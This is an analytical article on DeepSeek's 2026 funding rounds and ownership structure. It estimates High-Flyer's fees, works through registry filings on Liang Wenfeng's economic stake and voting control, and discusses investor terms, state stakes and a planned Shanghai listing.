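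The actual figure could be much lower. High-Flyer's funds try to beat a stock index, and some managers of such funds charge a performance fee only on returns above the index. If the index had risen 25%, that rule would cut total fees to just under $500 million. Salaries, taxes and the other partners' shares would also come out of the money before Liang could spend it on DeepSeek.

Liang and the other partners may also have had their own money in the funds. They would keep the whole gain on that money, which at the 2025 return would be 566 million yuan for every billion invested. Substantial insider holdings are plausible because High-Flyer stopped taking outside money some years ago, but the amount is not public.

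These sums cast some doubt on the $1.6 billion server estimate, which equals two years of fee revenue at the 2025 level. 2025 was an exceptional year, and it came after Patel and colleagues published. High-Flyer could have paid for that much hardware only from large reserves, perhaps built up around 2021, when it managed 100 billion yuan. Liang probably had such reserves, given the 20 billion yuan he reportedly put into DeepSeek's first funding round in 2026.

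### Why Liang sought outside money in 2026

In the July 2024 interview, Liang told Yu that DeepSeek had no plans to raise funds soon, because its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Two years later, it lacked money as well as access to advanced chips. The Information reported that DeepSeek decided to raise funds because it was alarmed by Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists computing infrastructure, hiring and model development as the main purposes of the funding.

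High-Flyer's fees could not cover spending on that scale. The first round, at 50 billion yuan, was about nine times the fee estimate above. Channelchek's *DeepSeek’s Founder Is Playing a Different Game With His Hedge Fund* compares the round with the 80 billion yuan High-Flyer has under management, which is less useful because those assets belong largely to investors.

Fees are also unreliable. In 2024, High-Flyer gave up market-neutral funds, which hedge against falls in the whole market. Eight of its nine products lost money in July 2026, during a sell-off in AI chip shares, although Chinese quantitative funds broadly recovered in August. In a year without gains, a 1% fee on 80 billion yuan would bring in only 0.8 billion yuan.

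Customers could not have paid for much of the computing either. The Information reported revenue of about 475 million yuan for January to July 2026, roughly ten times the total for all of 2025. That puts 2025 revenue at less than 50 million yuan, or about 5% of the price of Fire-Flyer II. DeepSeek still made a net loss in the first seven months of 2026.

A leaked document that surfaced on 23 July 2026 seems to give Liang's own reasons. It purports to be a transcript of a meeting with investors in May, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the remarks identify computing power as the one thing keeping China's leading AI developers from catching up with their American rivals. According to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026),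 they also cover Huawei's chips, a domestic alternative to Nvidia's.

The newsletter writer Linas considers the transcript credible because of a pricing rule it attributes to Liang, that hardware should pay for itself in ten months. This implies a profit of roughly six times the computing cost, close to the theoretical margin of 545% that DeepSeek published in March 2025. But a forger could also have used the published figure. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round days after the remarks spread. The timing suggests that the company took the leak seriously, which is some evidence that the transcript is real, though a damaging fake might have had the same effect.

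The remarks about a shortage of computing power at least agree with what Liang said on the record in 2024. More money would let DeepSeek buy Chinese chips or rent capacity, but the American export ban would still apply.

As of early December 2026, apparently no public record gives the supplier, quantity and price of any chip order DeepSeek has placed since the first round. One use of DeepSeek's money outside computing is better documented. Channelchek reports that it took a 2.31% strategic allocation in the stock-market listing of the robot maker Unitree and agreed not to sell for 36 months.

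## What the filings and deal reports of 2026 show about outside money and control

DeepSeek raised its registered capital three times in 2026. Liang took all of the April increase, and outside investors took nearly all of the July and November increases. They reportedly paid about 136 billion yuan ($20 billion) for a quarter of DeepSeek's economic value and got almost no voting rights.

| | April | July | November |
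|---|---|---|---|
| Registered capital (million yuan) | 15.000 | 16.447 | 19.919 |
| Liang, directly | 34% | 31.01% | 25.60% |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 66% | 60.19% | 49.70% |
| Hangzhou Chengli (first-round investors) | – | 8.52% | 7.04% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (second-round investors) | – | – | 17.265% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | – | 0.28% | 0.23% |
| Holder not named | – | – | 0.16% |
| Reported size of round (billion yuan) | – | about 51, with Liang's 20 | about 105.5 |
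| Reported valuation after the round (billion yuan) | – | 330 to 400 | 615.5 |
| Liang's effective stake | 89.5% | 81.7% | 67.4% |
| Votes Liang appears to direct | 100% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

The April entries come from Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*, and the July ones from Ao Jin's (敖瑾, 2026) *DeepSeek首轮融资落地*. The exact capital for November comes from the national register, as reported by the technology site IT之家 in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The remaining percentages are calculated assuming that existing shareholders bought nothing more. Liang's 5.1 million yuan of capital and Ningbo Cheng'en's 9.9 million stayed the same after April, so their percentages fell only because the total grew.

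### Liang's effective stake

Liang's effective share of Ningbo Cheng'en was 84.14% before 2026. If nothing changed inside that partnership, his effective stake in DeepSeek was:

- April: 34% + 66% × 84.14% = 89.5%
- July: 31.01% + 60.19% × 84.14% = 81.7%
- November: 25.60% + 49.70% × 84.14% = 67.42%

Liu still gave the old figure of 84.3% after the April increase. The November result matches IT之家's published figure of 67.42% to two decimal places. Whoever calculated that figure must have used the old proportions for Ningbo Cheng'en, which is some evidence that those proportions still applied.

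### What the first investors paid

The best evidence of the first round's price is a filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had to disclose its indirect investment in DeepSeek because it is listed on the stock market. According to Reuters, Korrun disclosed on 16 July that a fund it had backed paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which values the whole company at 350.9 billion yuan. The fund probably belonged to the investment firm Monolith, because Monolith's 9.7% stake in Hangzhou Chengli works out to the same share of DeepSeek, 0.83%.

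Other valuations were based on unnamed sources. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* gave a valuation above 330 billion yuan, while *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) gave about 400 billion. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) relied on the Korrun filing, as does the arithmetic below.

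金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) lists the contributions. The internet company Tencent paid about 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund paid 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital paid about 3 billion each. Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang Capital paid 1.5 billion each, and the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund paid 0.98 billion. These sums come to about 31 billion yuan. Liang reportedly added 20 billion, which made him the largest contributor.

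### Where Liang's 20 billion yuan went

The July filing shows no investment by Liang. The outsiders received 8.80% of DeepSeek, which at the Korrun price is worth 30.9 billion yuan, almost exactly what they reportedly paid. At the same price, 20 billion yuan would have bought Liang another 0.94 million yuan of registered capital, but his direct holding did not change. He did not invest through Hangzhou Chengli either, because the outside partners that Ao Jin lists own nearly all of it.

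Liang may have paid the 20 billion yuan for his April shares. Liu reports that Liang funded the entire 5 million yuan increase, but that is the registered amount, and he could have paid much more. If he paid 20 billion, each yuan of registered capital cost him 4,000 yuan, against about 21,300 for the July investors. The April deal would have valued DeepSeek at 60 billion yuan, which is far below the July valuation but close to the $10 billion (68 billion yuan) at which DeepSeek was reportedly seeking money in mid-April.

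The minority owners' loss of share also suggests that Liang paid a substantial amount in April. The increase cut their combined economic share from 15.7% to 10.5%. If he paid only 5 million yuan, his former classmates gave up a stake that was worth roughly 16 billion yuan three months later. They may have agreed to that in return for something else, but a substantial payment seems more likely.

The timing fits less well, because Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* reports that Liang committed the 20 billion in the funding round itself, weeks after the April increase was on the register. He could also have put the money into DeepSeek's reserves without taking new shares, lent it, or promised to pay later.

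The price the outsiders agreed to seems to include the new money. Subtracting their 30.9 billion yuan and Liang's 20 billion from the Korrun valuation leaves 300 billion, a likely starting point for negotiations. That would also explain the reports of 330 billion, which is roughly the starting value plus the outsiders' money. But this is only a hint, since subtracting the outsiders' money alone gives 320 billion, also a fairly round number.

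The source of the 20 billion is undocumented. Jiang describes it as "out of his own pocket". The sum is more than three times the above estimate of High-Flyer's total fees in 2025, before salaries and tax. If the money came from the fund business, it must have built up over many years.

Nearly all of Liang's reported fortune may be DeepSeek shares, and he could not spend that wealth without selling the shares or borrowing against them. Guo Wenqing (郭文青, 2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, cites the Hurun rich list, which ranked Liang seventh in China in October with 280 billion yuan. An 81.7% stake in DeepSeek was worth about 287 billion yuan at the first-round price. The press accounts of the filings mention no pledge of his shares.

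### The second round

DeepSeek started its second funding round in mid-July with a target of 50 billion yuan. Demand was so strong that it raised the target twice and finished at about 105.5 billion, according to Liu Xiaojie's Chinese report for Yicai, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* gives a similar total and dates the round to October.

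The November filing shows that 31 outside partners joined Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership formed in August. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (Yang Xiaoxiao 杨小小, 2026) lists each partner's share. The yuan amounts below assume that Tencent paid the 10 billion that the press reported.

| Investor | Share of Hangzhou Chengyan | Implied payment (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.5653% | 10.0 |
| CATL (three funds) | 9.5653% | 10.0 |
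| China Mobile | 7.6522% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.6522% | 8.0 |
| Monolith | 7.1740% | 7.5 |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.7826% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom, Meituan, vivo, Midea | 2.8696% each | 3.0 each |
| NetEase | 2.3913% | 2.5 |

The register shows only the ratios between these payments, but the amounts are consistent with the separately reported 7.5 billion yuan for Monolith. Hangzhou Chengyan's own registered capital of 3.44 billion yuan does not indicate the price. It is 1,000 times the partnership's registered holding in DeepSeek and about a thirtieth of what the partners seem to have paid.

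The widely repeated valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, which also appears in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), is probably 10 billion too high. Monolith paid 7.5 billion yuan for 7.174% of a 17.265% holding, or 1.2386% of DeepSeek, which implies a value of 605.5 billion. The 金融界 report put DeepSeek's value at about 500 billion before the new money, and adding 105.5 billion gives the same figure. The higher number may be one outlet's error that others copied.

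The filing also shows that about 32,000 yuan of DeepSeek's capital increase did not come from Hangzhou Chengyan, and the press accounts do not name the buyer of this 0.16% stake. At the second-round price, the stake would have cost 0.98 billion yuan, the same amount the state fund reportedly paid in the first round. The state fund is therefore the most likely buyer, and if it did buy the stake, it now holds 0.39% of DeepSeek.

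### Counting the votes

Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, the general partner of both investor partnerships. According to Guo Wenqing, Chengce's share of Hangzhou Chengyan fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the investors arrived. Its capital there is perhaps 5,000 yuan, but it casts the votes of a holding for which the investors paid over 100 billion yuan.

Adding these votes to Liang's own and to those of Ningbo Cheng'en gives:

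25.60% + 49.70% + 7.04% + 17.27% = 99.6%

The state fund appears to be the only outsider with a vote. (If Hangzhou Chengli bought the unexplained 0.16%, Liang's figure is 99.8%.) Liang's figure is calculated rather than published, and it depends on partnership agreements the public cannot read. Those agreements may require the general partner to consult the investors, or let the investors replace it. The figure also assumes that Liang controls Ningbo Chengpu, the general partner of Ningbo Cheng'en.

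Liang's control of DeepSeek depends much less on the investors' agreements than his exact percentage does. If every outside investor opposed him and they took over the votes of both investor partnerships, they would have 24.3% of DeepSeek, or about 24.7% with the state fund and the unexplained holding. Liang would still have 75.3% through his direct shares and Ningbo Cheng'en, enough to amend the articles or approve another capital increase without them.

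### What the direct 34% added

Liang's direct stake in DeepSeek rose from 1% to 34%, which Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* explains as giving him a veto over decisions that need a two-thirds vote. The increase gave him no new power over day-to-day decisions, because he already directed the votes of DeepSeek's main shareholder.

A personal veto would matter if Liang lost control of Ningbo Cheng'en, for instance after a quarrel with his partners or a dispute over Ningbo Chengpu. But the veto lasted less than three months. The July increase cut his direct stake to 31%, and by November it was below 26%.

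Even without Ningbo Cheng'en, Liang's direct shares and the investor partnerships would give him 49.9% of the votes, enough to block a change to the articles but just short of the majority needed to elect directors. He can also pledge or sell the shares in his own name without the consent of Ningbo Cheng'en's partners, which they could demand if it sold its holding. Investors may, however, have restricted him by contract.

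The April increase also left Liang with more of the economic value. If he had kept the old 84.3% stake and then sold the same proportions of DeepSeek to outsiders, he would have ended the year with about 63.5% instead of 67.4%.

### The terms investors accepted

Reuters, citing The Information, reported that first-round investors other than the state fund had to put their money into a partnership managed by Liang, received no votes and could not sell for five years. The state fund reportedly invested in DeepSeek directly, with votes and no lock-up. Reuters could not verify the report at the time, but the July filing confirmed the partnership and the fund's direct holding. The lock-up would be in a private agreement, so the register cannot confirm it.

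Guo Wenqing reports that second-round investors had no votes either. It is less clear whether they accepted the same five-year lock-up.

According to Yang Xiaoxiao, DeepSeek also looked for investors among companies that could be useful business partners, and first-round investors had priority in the second round. One would-be backer that several investment firms wanted as a client failed DeepSeek's screening and could not take part. Others asked for better terms through their fund managers and learned there was essentially no room to negotiate. Investors also received little information about the company.

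Some industrial companies had to join an investment firm's fund, which then joined Hangzhou Chengyan. Monolith's fund alone had money from 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue. These companies are invested in DeepSeek through two partnerships, Monolith's fund and Hangzhou Chengyan, and any say they have over Monolith's fund gives them no vote in DeepSeek.

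Yang also reports that a state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure. Some prospective investors held back because the expected return looked too low after taxes and costs. The round was still oversubscribed, so DeepSeek had little need to offer investors voting rights.

### Research protection, one-man rule or state influence

Liang's supporters can point to his statement to investors in May, reported by one of Jiang's sources, that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make AI models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. Investors without votes cannot force DeepSeek to rush out products or list early, and a five-year lock-up, if Liang enforces it, keeps them from leaving when results are slow.

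But the same votes would let Liang abandon long-term research. The available reports mention no clause that binds DeepSeek to research or to releasing its models openly. Investors are trusting Liang's intentions, and other shareholders could not remove him if those intentions changed or his judgement failed. The officer who monitored DeepSeek's management in early 2025 worked for Liang's fund business, and oversight by his own employee hardly makes up for the other shareholders' lack of power over him.

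Liang still faces limits outside the shareholders' meeting. The Company Law makes him liable for harm from related-party dealings, and researchers can leave. According to Liu, some had left for ByteDance and Xiaomi before the April filing. DeepSeek may also need more money, and investors without votes could refuse to join a third round, although demand for the second suggests that others would take their place.

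The Chinese state holds 0.2% to 0.4% of DeepSeek through the AI fund, which gives it too few votes to block any decision. As a direct shareholder, however, the fund can attend meetings and has its own right to inspect DeepSeek's accounts, which the investors in the partnerships lack. It is also free to sell its stake, which gives it bargaining power that those investors do not have. The reports do not mention a board seat or a special veto for the fund.

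State money makes up a larger share, at 27% of the second round according to Liu's November report. That figure is plausible, since China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, two vehicles of the investment bank CICC and the China Life-linked fund together hold about 25% of Hangzhou Chengyan. The state investors' stake amounts to less than 5% of DeepSeek's economic value, and they received no votes. Beijing has much more power over DeepSeek as a regulator than as a shareholder, and it had that power before it invested.

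The filings are most consistent with Liang alone controlling DeepSeek. He may well keep that control to protect research, but the ownership structure would look the same if he had a different reason.

### The planned Shanghai listing

Reuters reported on 9 September 2026 that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). 金融界 reports that a source confirmed this to a Chinese newspaper the same day. CITIC was examining DeepSeek's business and finances, but the two had not signed a formal tutoring agreement, under which a securities firm prepares a company for listing. A CITIC subsidiary then invested about 8 billion yuan in the second round, so CITIC has a financial interest in DeepSeek's share price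 as well as in the fee it earns.

Later that month DeepSeek appointed Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture firm GL Ventures, as chief financial officer. Liu's November report cites market talk of a prospectus by the end of 2026 and a listing in 2027. Liang had earlier said he was in no hurry to list and that listing was not the goal. As of early December, apparently no one had publicly reported a signed tutoring agreement or a prospectus, so the year-end date for a prospectus looks ambitious.

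Liang controls the two-thirds of votes needed to turn DeepSeek into a joint-stock company, the legal form required for a listing. After a listing, public shareholders would hold votes directly rather than through a partnership. If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, and every share carried one vote, the share of votes Liang controls would fall from 99.6% to about 90%.
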